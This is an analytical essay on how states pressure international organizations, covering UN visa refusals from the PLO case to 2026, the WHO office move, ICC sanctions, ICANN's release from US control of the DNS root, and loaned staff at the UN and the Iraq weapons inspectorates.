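The Assembly gave the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) observer status in 1974, after which the PLO kept a mission in New York. In December 1987 Congress made it illegal for the PLO to maintain any office in the United States. The State Department believed the country had a duty to let the mission stay, but the attorney general, Edwin Meese, concluded that the act required him to close it regardless of the headquarters agreement.

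The Secretary-General invoked section 21 and named an arbitrator, but the United States did not name one, saying arbitration would be inappropriate while the matter was before its own courts. The Assembly then asked the World Court whether the United States had to arbitrate. In April 1988 the judges answered unanimously that it did, since a state cannot use its domestic law to escape a treaty obligation. They did not rule on whether closing the mission would break the agreement, because the Assembly had not asked them to.

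The arbitration never took place. In June a federal judge in New York, Edmund Palmieri, ruled that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the agreement, so the act did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal. The mission survived because a judge in the host state read the statute generously. The World Court's opinion may have encouraged him, but it could not have kept the office open by itself.

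### Arafat and the move to Geneva

That November the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, applied for a visa to address the Assembly. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, refused, citing the PLO's involvement in terrorism. The UN's legal counsel considered the refusal a breach of the agreement, and the Assembly deplored it by 151 votes to 2. It then voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. The next day he renounced terrorism at a press conference, and the United States opened talks with the PLO within hours.

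The refusal kept Arafat out of New York but did not stop him from speaking, and the Assembly had shown that it could meet elsewhere for a few days. Refusing a visa to a resident diplomat can have a more lasting effect. In 2014 the United States kept out Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for UN ambassador, because of his link to the group that seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Congress passed Public Law 113-100 to bar him. Iran eventually appointed somebody else, so the host had in effect vetoed another member's choice of representative.

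### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

On 29 August 2025, shortly before the Assembly met, the State Department announced it was denying and revoking the visas of PLO and Palestinian Authority officials. The ban covered President Mahmoud Abbas and 80 others, according to JURIST's *EU requests US to reverse visa ban on Palestine officials*. Staff of the New York mission received waivers. Several Western governments were about to recognize a Palestinian state, and the department wanted the Palestinians to stop seeking such recognition and pursuing Israel in international courts.

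In making the American legal case, the department appealed to national security interests. It also granted the waivers "per the UN Headquarters Agreement", which implied that its duty extended only to the resident mission. *US Bars Palestinian Delegation* (Ryan, 2025) notes that American law also gives the executive discretion to refuse visas on security or foreign policy grounds, and that American courts generally will not review a consul's decision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video*, Washington maintains that it can refuse visas for reasons of security, extremism and foreign policy.

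Three UN human rights experts replied in United Nations (2025) that the agreement requires visas whether or not the United States recognizes Palestine, and that the host cannot add its own conditions. Their argument is the stronger one. Section 11 covers people the UN invites as well as resident diplomats, and the World Court held in 1988 that a domestic statute does not excuse a state from a treaty obligation. Even if the security reservation is valid, it is hard to read it as covering a complaint about lawsuits and diplomatic recognition. In the US Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* (2018), Congress also acknowledged an obligation to permit and facilitate entry for people on authorized UN business.

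The Palestinians took their complaint to the Committee on Relations with the Host Country. In *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Permanent Observer*, Mansour (2025) asked its chair to help get the visas issued. The UN mission of Cyprus (2025), which chairs the committee, describes it as the only UN body with a mandate to consider problems with the headquarters agreement. The committee can report to the Assembly and make recommendations to the Secretary-General, but it cannot order anyone to issue a visa.

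On 19 September the Assembly voted by 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas speak by recorded video. The United States, Israel, Nauru, Palau and Paraguay voted against. According to the United Nations (2025) summary of the meeting, the American delegate defended the refusal by criticizing Palestinian conduct, especially payments to the families of attackers. Russia voted for the video but did not want its vote taken as support for remote meetings, and Iran insisted that the arrangement did not release the host from its duty. The resolution was not to set a precedent.

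A year later, on 16 September 2026, the State Department extended the ban, complaining that the Palestinian Authority had kept up its court cases and its payments to prisoners' families (Lee, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*, 2026). The next day the Assembly again voted to allow participation by video, by 152 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions. It also called for the ban to be reversed immediately (Gulf Times, *UN General Assembly votes in favor of allowing Palestinian participation*, 2026). The exception was becoming routine, as this time the permission covered senior Palestinian officials at UN meetings for the following year.

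The United States went further with Sudan and reportedly used the visa to bargain. Reuters' *US ties Sudanese army leader's UN visa to ceasefire plan, sources say* (2026) cites sources saying that American officials would let General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan attend only if he accepted a 90-day ceasefire in Sudan's civil war. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that his foreign minister spoke in his place, rejected foreign intervention and asked the UN to document the incident formally. Although a ceasefire might well have been good for Sudan, the host was imposing a condition on one member's access, which the agreement promises to all members.

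Other delegations also had trouble. Oduah (2026), in *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members*, cites Iranian state media as saying that the United States had refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's party, including his communications team. Bociurkiw (2026), in *The Great UN Guest-List Purge*, writes that Uganda, which normally sends 30 to 50 officials, could bring only five. He heard that Colombians, however, were getting visas easily now that a Trump-endorsed president had taken office. The year before, the United States had revoked the visa of the previous president, Gustavo Petro. The comparison rests partly on conversations with unnamed sources, but if it is right, access to the UN has started to depend on a government's relations with Washington.

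### When a missing visa changes a vote

None of these refusals seems to have changed the result of an Assembly vote. Members have permanent missions in New York, so someone already there can vote. The margins have also been very large.

A technical body is more exposed, because its experts often fly in for each meeting. Suppose a panel of 21 experts needs a majority of those present to declare a laboratory in the host state unsafe, and 11 are in favour. If the host's consulates issue visas too late for two of the 11 to attend, the motion fails by 9 votes to 10. The host has not refused anyone a visa, and it can blame a backlog. Remote voting would solve this, but absent experts would still miss the informal conversations and might not be able to see confidential evidence.

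The excluded state can also retaliate against the body. In 2019 all members of the UN Disarmament Commission lost their formal session because Russia objected that the head of its delegation had not received a visa.

### Moving the seat

An organization can respond to an abusive host by leaving. The UN, for example, can decide to move its headquarters without American consent under section 23 of the 1947 agreement. An organization that leaves still has duties to its host, as the World Court explained in an opinion of December 1980.

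WHO had a regional office in Alexandria. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab members wanted to move the office to Amman, Jordan. WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt let either party ask to revise it. If talks did not succeed within a year, either could end it with two years' notice. WHO and Egypt disagreed about whether this clause applied to moving the office, so the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice.

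The judges found, by 12 votes to 1, that the duties did not depend on the clause alone. An organization and its host must consult in good faith about whether and how to move. If the move goes ahead, they must negotiate an orderly transfer that disrupts the organization's work as little as possible. Whichever side wants the move must give reasonable notice. The court left the length of that notice to the parties but pointed to the periods in host agreements as a guide. The office stayed in Alexandria for another two decades and then moved to Cairo.

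The duties also bind the host, which cannot lawfully evict an organization overnight. They therefore help a body in a dispute with its host, as long as the dispute moves slowly. On the Egyptian timetable, a body that began talks in January 2027 would be free to leave in January 2030. A three-year wait is tolerable for a regional health office, but would be much less so for an inspectorate whose host had started to obstruct it during an emergency.

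### Sanctions on a court in another country

A state can also pressure a body that it neither hosts nor belongs to. The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The United States has never joined it. In February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Trump authorized sanctions on the court's officials. By the end of that year, the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

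The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States and bar Americans and American companies from providing them services. Most of the effect comes through private firms. A European bank that does not have to obey American law may still close a judge's account, because it needs access to dollars and fears a penalty. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking at a French hotel. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In the autumn of 2025 the ICC nonetheless decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

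It is less clear whether such pressure changes the court's decisions. The warrant for Netanyahu was still in force at the end of 2025, but the court's earlier handling of Afghanistan is more troubling. In April 2019 the United States revoked the visa of the previous chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, who wanted to investigate possible crimes there, including by American forces. About a week later a panel of judges refused to authorize the investigation, partly because they expected little cooperation from the states involved. An appeals panel reversed that decision in 2020, and the United States then sanctioned Bensouda. Her successor, Khan, resumed the work in 2021 but set aside the part about American forces, saying that he had limited resources and that the Taliban and Islamic State had committed worse crimes. Those reasons may have been sincere, but the United States avoided an investigation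 of its forces, and its pressure had given the court's officials a reason not to pursue one.

### What hosts lose

Refusing visas does some harm to a host state's reputation. In FDD's *U.S. 'Denying and Revoking Visas' of Palestinian Authority and PLO Officials* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supported the 2025 ban, the analyst David May predicted that other countries would see the United States as vindictive and Abbas as a martyr. Most American allies did vote to let Abbas speak by video. But the United States suffered little other harm from the ban and renewed it a year later.

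The economic loss would be larger if the UN left. New York City estimated in 2016 that the UN and the diplomats around it added $3.69 billion a year to the local economy. But most of that money goes to the city, while the federal government decides on visas, so the officials who refuse a visa would not bear the loss. Leaving would also be expensive for the UN, which would need a new home for its staff and nearly 200 missions. It might lose the goodwill of the United States, the member that owes the most in dues.

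Ryan suggests that members should consider planning to meet in Geneva or at another UN venue when the host obstructs access. He thinks that even signalling this option would reinforce the principle that the UN is not tied to a single site. The Assembly did move a meeting to Geneva in 1988. Video has since made it easier to hear an excluded leader, but it also means the host loses less by excluding one, because the other delegations still come to New York.

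A small state that hosts many international organizations is a safer choice of host than a great power, because it has more to lose by obstructing one of them. Geneva is home to dozens, and if Switzerland turned away one body's delegates, the others would have reason to look elsewhere. But a small state cannot offer much protection from a great power's sanctions. When the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, the Netherlands could not keep them from losing their accounts.

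## How did the United States hold ICANN, and what changed when it let go?

ICANN, the California corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has none of the UN's immunities. Until 2016 it also did its most sensitive work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which no other government had. The United States then gave up the contract voluntarily, as hosts and large funders rarely do.

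### The root

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, but people use names. Someone in Paris who types bakery.ir sends a query to a server at their internet provider. If that server has no record of the site or of .ir, it queries one of thirteen root servers for the location of .ir. The root servers all use a single list, the root zone file, which gives the location of every ending, such as .com, .org or .ir. The provider's server can then get the bakery's address from the .ir server. *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016) explains that if an ending is missing from the list, typical users cannot reach it or any site under it.

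ICANN decides which endings go on the list and who runs each one. For a country's ending, it looks for a technically competent operator, normally based in that country, that the local government does not object to. It also gives blocks of numerical addresses to the five regional registries.

The American government had paid for much of the early network, and it kept some control of the root when ICANN took over managing it in 1998. No statute gave the government authority over ICANN, so it relied on agreements. One was a contract for the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, which authorized ICANN to manage the root file and the addresses. Under another, Verisign, the company that runs .com, made each change to the file after ICANN proposed it and the Commerce Department approved it. A looser 2009 agreement provided for regular reviews of ICANN, but either side could end it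 at any time.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, the department never refused a change that ICANN requested. The government later told a court that its role was "largely symbolic". But an unused veto can still have an effect, because others may not propose changes they expect to be blocked. That may have happened in a long dispute over pornography.

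### The .xxx domain

In 2004 ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a voluntary web address ending for pornographic sites. Sites that joined would follow rules on matters such as child protection and credit card fraud, and parents could filter out all .xxx sites at once. ICM had applied for a "sponsored" domain, which needed broad support from a clearly defined community. ICANN's outside evaluators thought ICM had no such community behind it. They found only two of the ten applicants satisfactory on every count, so ICANN's board gave the others another chance. On 1 June 2005 the board voted 6 to 3 to negotiate a contract with ICM.

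In July 2005 several governments complained that ICANN had not consulted them. The American delegate replied that it would be very difficult to object so late. Then the Family Research Council and other conservative groups began a campaign against .xxx, and the Commerce Department received nearly 6,000 letters and emails. Three arbitrators later reviewed these events, and ICANN (2016) filed their declaration as evidence in another case.

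On 11 August, five days before the expected vote on the contract, Michael Gallagher, an assistant secretary of commerce, asked ICANN to allow more time for objections. The chair of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise the board, made a similar request the next day. ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, later acknowledged that he had suggested the chair's letter. Documents that ICM obtained from the government showed that Commerce officials had earlier seemed to favour .xxx. They also gave some indication that the department might keep the domain out of the root even if ICANN approved it.

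The board postponed its decision. On 10 May 2006 it voted 9 to 5 against the draft contract but kept the application open. eWeek's *Domain Wars* reported soon afterwards on newly released emails that alleged American pressure on ICANN involving Karl Rove, President Bush's political strategist. ICM revised the contract twice more, and on 30 March 2007 the board rejected the whole application, again by 9 to 5. Susan Crawford, one of the five dissenters, said ICANN made trouble for itself by reacting to political pressure. Another director denied that such pressure had swayed the board.

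ICM asked for an independent review, the first under ICANN's bylaws. In February 2010 the arbitrators found, by two to one, that the board had accepted ICM's sponsorship in June 2005 and had broken its own documented policy by reopening the question. Their findings were only advisory, but ICANN (2010) accepted some of them that June. ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) records that the board approved the contract on 18 March 2011, and eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011) reports a vote of 9 to 3.

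The European Commission now wanted Washington to intervene. On 6 April its vice-president, Neelie Kroes, asked the US commerce secretary to support high-level talks among governments before .xxx went live. Domain Incite took this as an implicit request for delay. Nine days later the Commerce Department told Verisign to add .xxx to the root. Lawrence Strickling, the official responsible, replied to Kroes that ICANN had ignored the clear advice of governments, including his own. But he did not think reversing ICANN's decision unilaterally was in America's long-term interest, according to TheDomains' *Here Is the Letter the EU Sent to the US* (2011).

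### Was it capture?

The 2007 rejection shows some signs of capture. Two of the three arbitrators found that ICANN had not applied its policy neutrally and fairly, as its bylaws required. Any government could write to the board, but only the United States, through its Commerce Department, could keep a domain out of the root. Elizabeth Williams, who had led the evaluation of ICM's sponsorship and gave evidence for the company, said that using that power would have called ICANN's whole reason for existing into question.

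It is less clear that the decision served only one party. Brazil and several European governments had raised concerns before Gallagher did, and Australia later declared strong opposition. The board might also have rejected .xxx without American pressure. Its evaluators had doubted the support for ICM from the start, and parts of the pornography industry, which was supposed to provide it, had turned against the plan.

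A majority of the arbitrators called the governments' views "undoubtedly very influential" but could not say they were decisive. The majority reasoned that a board that had simply yielded to pressure would have disposed of the application much earlier. This argument is not strong, because Gallagher had asked only for a delay, and the board gave him one.

The board's rejection of .xxx may have been a captured decision, but it is poor evidence that the United States had captured ICANN. The board approved the same domain four years later against American wishes, while the United States still had its veto.

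### Why the United States let go

The American veto was politically difficult to keep and to use, because it gave other governments a reason to demand a replacement for ICANN. In July 2005 a UN working group proposed four ways to govern the internet. Three of them would have replaced ICANN or made it answer to an intergovernmental body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System*. That November the United States, the European Union and more than 100 other countries agreed to leave ICANN in place, but the demands continued. India later proposed a UN committee of 50 states to oversee internet policy.

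Governments that lost patience could also abandon ICANN's root list. Internet providers use it by convention, and a government can order those on its territory to use a different one. If enough governments did so, the same name could lead to different sites in different countries. Stone describes this kind of limit on a leading state.

American officials behaved as though they understood this. In May 2011 Strickling wanted ICANN to settle governments' objections before it admitted large numbers of new domain endings, and he hinted that the United States might otherwise reconsider ICANN's special role (Ermert 2011, *US Gets Threatening Over ICANN's New Internet Domain Plan*). But when opponents of the new endings asked the US government to overturn ICANN's decision, he refused, saying that such requests gave "ammunition" to countries that wanted to restrict their citizens' access to information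 (Domain Incite, *US says it will not block the new gTLD program*).

On 14 March 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that held the contract, announced that it planned to hand over its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, governments and users who already took part in ICANN's work. It asked ICANN to organize the drafting of a plan, which had to have broad support and keep the domain name system secure and the internet open. Above all, NTIA would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental body as its successor.

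This last condition ruled out what India and its allies had asked for. The United States was giving up its control but making sure that no group of governments inherited it. That was partly self-interest, but many of the engineers and companies involved did not want a treaty body either. In a letter to three Republican senators, NTIA (2016) defended the plan by arguing that both parties had aimed to privatize the system since 1997 and that other governments used the American role to justify their demands for UN control.

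### What replaced the contract

The contract expired at the end of September 2016, and the new arrangements took full effect on 1 October.

| Matter | Under the American contract | Since 1 October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the root | The Commerce Department approved them | ICANN instructs Verisign without government approval |
| Running the root functions | ICANN, under contract to the department | A subsidiary, under contract to ICANN |
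| Last resort against a bad board | The department could decline to renew the contract | The Empowered Community can remove the board |
| Independent review | Advisory | Binding |
| Legal home | California | California |

The Empowered Community consists of the groups that make up ICANN, such as those for the registries, ordinary users and governments. It appoints the directors and can remove one or all of them. It can also reject budgets, inspect the accounts, start a binding review and block changes to the most important bylaws. It can use these powers only after petitions and consultations, so it acts more slowly than a government department with a contract to enforce. But no single member can use them for its own purposes.

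The drafters were particularly worried about capture. They tested the plan against 37 imagined crises, including one in which a single group of stakeholders takes control of ICANN. They also limited the governments' committee, which had 171 members in 2016. Its formal advice now needs full consensus, so a bloc of governments cannot outvote the rest, and the board can still reject that advice by a 60 percent vote. If the Empowered Community challenges a board action taken on the committee's advice, the committee has no part in the decision.

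ICM would have been better off under these rules. It won its case in 2010, but the board was free to ignore the result, and ICM waited another year for its contract.

### The case against the transfer

Many members of Congress feared that the plan would let hostile governments or the UN gain influence over ICANN and use it to restrict speech. They also worried about .mil and .gov, the domain endings used by the American armed forces and government. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to forbid the transfer unless Congress authorized it by law. The bill also required a contract guaranteeing the United States exclusive control of both endings forever.

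Congress had delayed the transfer by barring NTIA from spending money on it in the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a milder bill, which would have given Congress 30 legislative days to review the final plan. But the stopgap spending law of September 2016 left out the ban, and the contract lapsed the next day.

The feared UN takeover had not happened by late 2026. ICANN was still a private corporation in California, and no intergovernmental body had taken over its work. Marby (2016) had confirmed on ICANN's behalf, in *U.S. Government Administered Top Level Domains*, that it would notify NTIA of any request to reassign the U.S. government's own domains. This was less than the permanent contract Cruz wanted.

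The opponents' best argument was that the transition removed a safeguard. If ICANN had gone bankrupt or fallen under the control of one faction, the United States could have given the root functions to someone else. No single party can do that now. But the safeguard was only as reliable as the US government. The department that was supposed to protect ICANN from undue influence had itself come under pressure from an organized letter-writing campaign in 2005, and a government that has since used visas to bargain with UN delegations might well have used a veto over the root too.

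### American law after the contract

American courts still had jurisdiction over ICANN after the contract ended. In June 2014 victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives tried to collect on seven judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea, worth about $1.8 billion in total. They wanted a court in Washington to make ICANN hand over the three countries' domains, including Iran's .ir, so that they could sell or license the right to run them. The US government supported ICANN. A district judge ruled that, under local law, a country's domain was not property that creditors could seize.

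The appeals court also ruled for ICANN in August 2016, but for a different reason. It assumed, without deciding, that the domains were property and that the three governments had some interest in them. It then used the power to protect third parties that Congress had given courts in the law on terrorism judgments. Henderson, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that changing the entry for .ir in the root would not transfer the records kept on Iran's servers. The root would have directed users to a new server that could not find the Iranian sites. Other countries might then have permanently abandoned ICANN's root.

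The ruling leaves ICANN with less protection than the result suggests. The judges did not decide whether a country's domain is property, and they relied on a discretionary power. The victims had also forfeited two other exceptions to Iran's immunity by failing to argue them properly, a mistake other creditors might avoid.

The transfer may have weakened ICANN's position in court. ICANN had argued that it could not reassign a domain by itself, and the judges remarked that the United States might have to be a party to the case. Two months later, the Commerce Department gave up its power to approve changes to the root. If a creditor sued today, reassigning the domain would no longer require the department's approval.

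On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to impose "strict sanctions" on Russia. He wanted it to revoke .ru and two other Russian domain endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. Göran Marby, who then ran ICANN, refused within days, saying that ICANN had no authority to levy sanctions and that its purpose was to make the internet work, as Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* reported. The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand* also quotes him as saying that nobody has the ability to shut the internet down.

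ICANN was right to refuse Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains, because a body that removed one country's domain for waging war would soon receive similar requests about others. The refusal also shows that ICANN could turn down a country that the United States was supporting. But it is a limited test of ICANN's independence from the United States, since Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN.

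The US Treasury has this power through sanctions law, which binds ICANN like any other American company. ICANN may therefore need a licence to serve people or organizations that the Treasury has listed. The sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025 showed how freely a president can add names to that list. If the Treasury listed the operator of a country's domain and refused ICANN a licence, the existing entry in the root might stay in place, but ICANN might be unable to update it when the operator changed its servers.

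California has some power too, because its attorney general supervises non-profit corporations such as ICANN. In 2020 he urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry, and ICANN did.

ICANN could avoid oversight by the attorney general, and some of its exposure to American courts and sanctions, by moving to a city such as Geneva. But Verisign, which edits the root file, is also an American company, so ICANN would have to move that work abroad too.

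## Whom do loaned staff serve?

A state can also gain influence over an organization by lending it staff. Organizations accept because loaned staff cost them little, and because governments employ most of the specialists in some fields, such as biological weapons. The lending state may then control the career of someone inside the organization. Its influence over that person depends on who pays them, who can end the posting early and where they will work afterwards.

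| Kind of loan | Who pays | Who can end it early | Usual next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| National expert seconded to the European Commission | The home employer, plus allowances from the Commission | Either side, with notice | Back with the home employer |
| Specialist lent free to the UN ("type II gratis personnel") | A government or other donor | Either side, with a month's notice | Back with the donor |
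| Associate expert (a junior officer) at the UN | A sponsoring government | The sponsor, by ending the funding | Often a UN post |
| Cost-free expert at the IAEA | A government | The government, by ending the funding | Often a government body or laboratory |
| Soviet official seconded to the UN | The UN | In practice, the Soviet government | A Soviet ministry or institute |

### Soviet secondment and the Yakimetz case

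For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union sent its citizens to the UN on fixed-term contracts and then called them home, letting hardly any make a career there. The UN paid their salaries, but they had to hand over part of them to their own government. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978, later described taking instructions from Moscow while he held the post. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take such instructions, but an official whose family and next job were in the Soviet Union could hardly invoke it.

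Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 on a five-year contract and later moved to an office that planned UN programmes. The UN extended his contract to 26 December 1983. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet government posts. The UN put him on paid leave and barred him from its buildings. His manager wanted to keep him, and the General Assembly had decided in 1982 that staff with five years of good service should get "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, let the contract lapse anyway.

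The UN's staff tribunal rejected Yakimetz's appeal in 1984. It treated a secondment as an agreement among three parties, so the UN could not extend his without the Soviet government's consent. It also accepted that the Secretary-General had considered him for a career post. In May 1987 the World Court advised, by 11 votes to 3, that the tribunal had made no legal error about the Charter. Judge Stephen Schwebel dissented, arguing that if the Secretary-General believed he needed Moscow's consent, he could not have considered Yakimetz properly.

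The UN did not dismiss Yakimetz, and it paid him to the end of his contract. But any other seconded official could see that he would probably lose his UN job as well if he broke with his government. The Soviet government only began letting its citizens take permanent UN contracts in the late 1980s.

### The UN's loaned military officers

In the 1990s, the staff loans that caused trouble came mostly from rich Western countries. The UN created a peacekeeping department in 1992, when it was starting many new missions and had few people who could plan them. In February 1993 the General Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to ask member states for qualified staff. Within a couple of years, military officers on loan made up nearly a quarter of the department's 400 or so staff.

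McClure and Orlov (1999), in *Is the UN Peacekeeping Role in Eclipse?*, count 111 loaned officers in June 1997. NATO countries had sent 69 of them, Argentina, Australia and Brazil had sent 19, and the rest of the world had sent 23. Poorer countries could seldom afford to keep an officer in New York, although they were supplying a growing share of the peacekeepers in the field. Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmed Kamal, called the arrangement an "unjustified infiltration". The delegate of Laos warned that loaned officers could end up running the department (United Nations, 1998).

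McClure and Orlov, writing in the US Army War College's journal, thought the loans had made the department much more effective. They also thought loaned officers gave franker advice than permanent staff, because their careers did not depend on the favour of UN colleagues. This is a fair point about pressure from inside the secretariat, but the officers' careers did depend on their own armed forces, so they had less reason to be frank about those forces. Neither McClure and Orlov nor the developing countries cited a decision that the officers had turned in their governments' favour. McClure and Orlov say only that many early procedures had a military, even NATO, flavour. The developing countries had shown unequal access, which does not by itself establish capture.

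On 15 September 1997 the Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, which allowed such loans in only two situations. The UN could borrow people for a limited time to do very specialized work that nobody on its staff could do. It could also borrow them for urgent help with a new or larger mandate until the Assembly had approved a budget. All other loans had to end. The European Union asked for an orderly phase-out that would not disrupt the UN's work (United Nations, 1997).

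The phase-out was not very orderly. The Secretary-General first planned to finish it by the end of 1999. In April 1998 the head of peacekeeping, Bernard Miyet, promised to do it a year sooner, hoping that developing countries would agree to paid posts in return. This surprised the lending countries, and the United States warned against haste. Developing countries also complained. According to the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*, one delegate said that the secretariat kept giving different figures for the number of loaned staff. Members settled on a deadline of 28 February 1999. The peacekeeping department met it, but most of the departing officers had little or no time with their replacements.

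The department had asked for 106 paid posts to replace 134 loaned officers. United Nations budget records show that about 36 of these posts required serving military or police officers. The UN would pay these officers, but they would still return to governments that decided their promotions.

### The 1999 rules and the loans since then

The UN implemented the resolution through an administrative instruction, *Gratis personnel* (1999), which took effect that June. A department that wants to borrow someone must tell all member states, so that it cannot ask only a state it favours. Loaned staff may not take instructions from any government or pass on unpublished information. They normally may not supervise UN staff, and they cannot apply for a UN post until six months after they leave. The donor pays all their costs except official travel.

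These limits are sensible, but the donor can still withdraw its expert with a month's notice, without giving a reason. A government that disliked what its expert was finding could therefore recall the expert rather than issue orders. The UN also has less power over loaned experts than over its own staff. To remove one immediately for a serious breach, it must seek the donor's agreement, though it can bar the expert from its premises in the meantime. The instruction also completely exempted one body, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, which newspapers had been linking to American espionage since January.

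Loans have since grown again. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) counts 6,166 gratis personnel in 2022 and 2023, of whom 81 percent were interns. The number of specialists covered by the 1999 rules nearly tripled from the previous two years. The UN wanted them for jobs such as teaching people to use heavy equipment or deal with improvised bombs. The imbalance among lenders has also eased. The number of countries and other donors that lent these specialists or technical cooperation experts rose from 19 to 57, and Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia together supplied a third of the people.

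Associate experts are young professionals, usually from the country that pays for them, and the six-month ban on applying for UN posts does not cover them. Of the 2,612 who served between 2014 and 2023, 966 moved into staff posts, 88 percent of them from developed countries. A government that can afford to sponsor its young graduates therefore gives them a much better chance of a UN career, although they no longer depend on its money once hired.

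### Two inspectorates for Iraq

The clearest comparison between loaned staff and a body's own employees comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid the country of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had the same task but employed its staff differently. The table draws mainly on UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

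| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Their governments | The UN |
| Source of money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets; Iraqi oil revenue after 1996 | Iraqi oil revenue |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | From governments | Mainly from commercial suppliers |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
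| First inspection | Within two months | After nearly three years, because Iraq refused entry |

UNSCOM started with no approved budget, and its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money. The UN matched their donations with money from Iraqi assets frozen in the United States. Iraq then agreed to sell oil under UN supervision, and 0.8 percent of the proceeds went to UNSCOM's running costs. But governments continued to pay nearly all of its staff.

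The loans had great advantages at first. Many countries sent their best experts, and inspectors were working in Iraq within weeks. They oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and found enough evidence of a biological programme to make Iraq admit to parts of it. Governments later became less generous and tended to send less experienced people. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspector back for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning what their predecessors had known.

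### How the United States used UNSCOM

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this intelligence had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous December. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the administration had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the services' coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. American officials pointed out that UN resolutions called on states to help UNSCOM with intelligence. They blamed Iraq for using the same services to guard both its weapons and its leaders.

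A second, worse report followed in March. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, The Washington Post had learned of another operation that began in 1996. American technicians hid antennas in equipment they were installing to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas were there to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about this and had no use for the messages. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekéus and the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman would not discuss the allegation, but said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

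The hidden antennas were a serious abuse, but they don't quite meet the definition of capture, because nobody has shown that they changed UNSCOM's findings. The United States used UNSCOM's access to Iraq for its own purposes but left UNSCOM's decisions alone. The radio interception is harder to judge, because it helped UNSCOM choose what to look for, and the United States selected what UNSCOM received. Either way, the damage was severe, because Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and now had good evidence.

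UNSCOM received a share of the oil revenue from 1996, but this income did not protect it from the eavesdropping, which reportedly began that year and continued for about three years. UNSCOM was vulnerable because it relied on one government for technicians and equipment that it could not check for itself.

### What UNMOVIC gained and lost

A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended in March 1999 that UN employees replace loaned experts wherever possible. Following this advice, UNMOVIC's founding plan, United Nations (2000), placed most staff under Article 100 and allowed cost-free experts only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Governments could send intelligence to a single office and to the chairman, but were to receive none in return.

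Under UNMOVIC, governments lost their say over who became an inspector. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as he knew, seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC, which did not have to tell the British government whom it hired. UNMOVIC trained experts from more than 50 countries and kept them on a roster for short-term contracts. This mix of nationalities made it harder for Iraq to claim that every team was serving a foreign power. UNMOVIC also bought its own instruments and satellite images, which had become much sharper and easier to buy since 1991.

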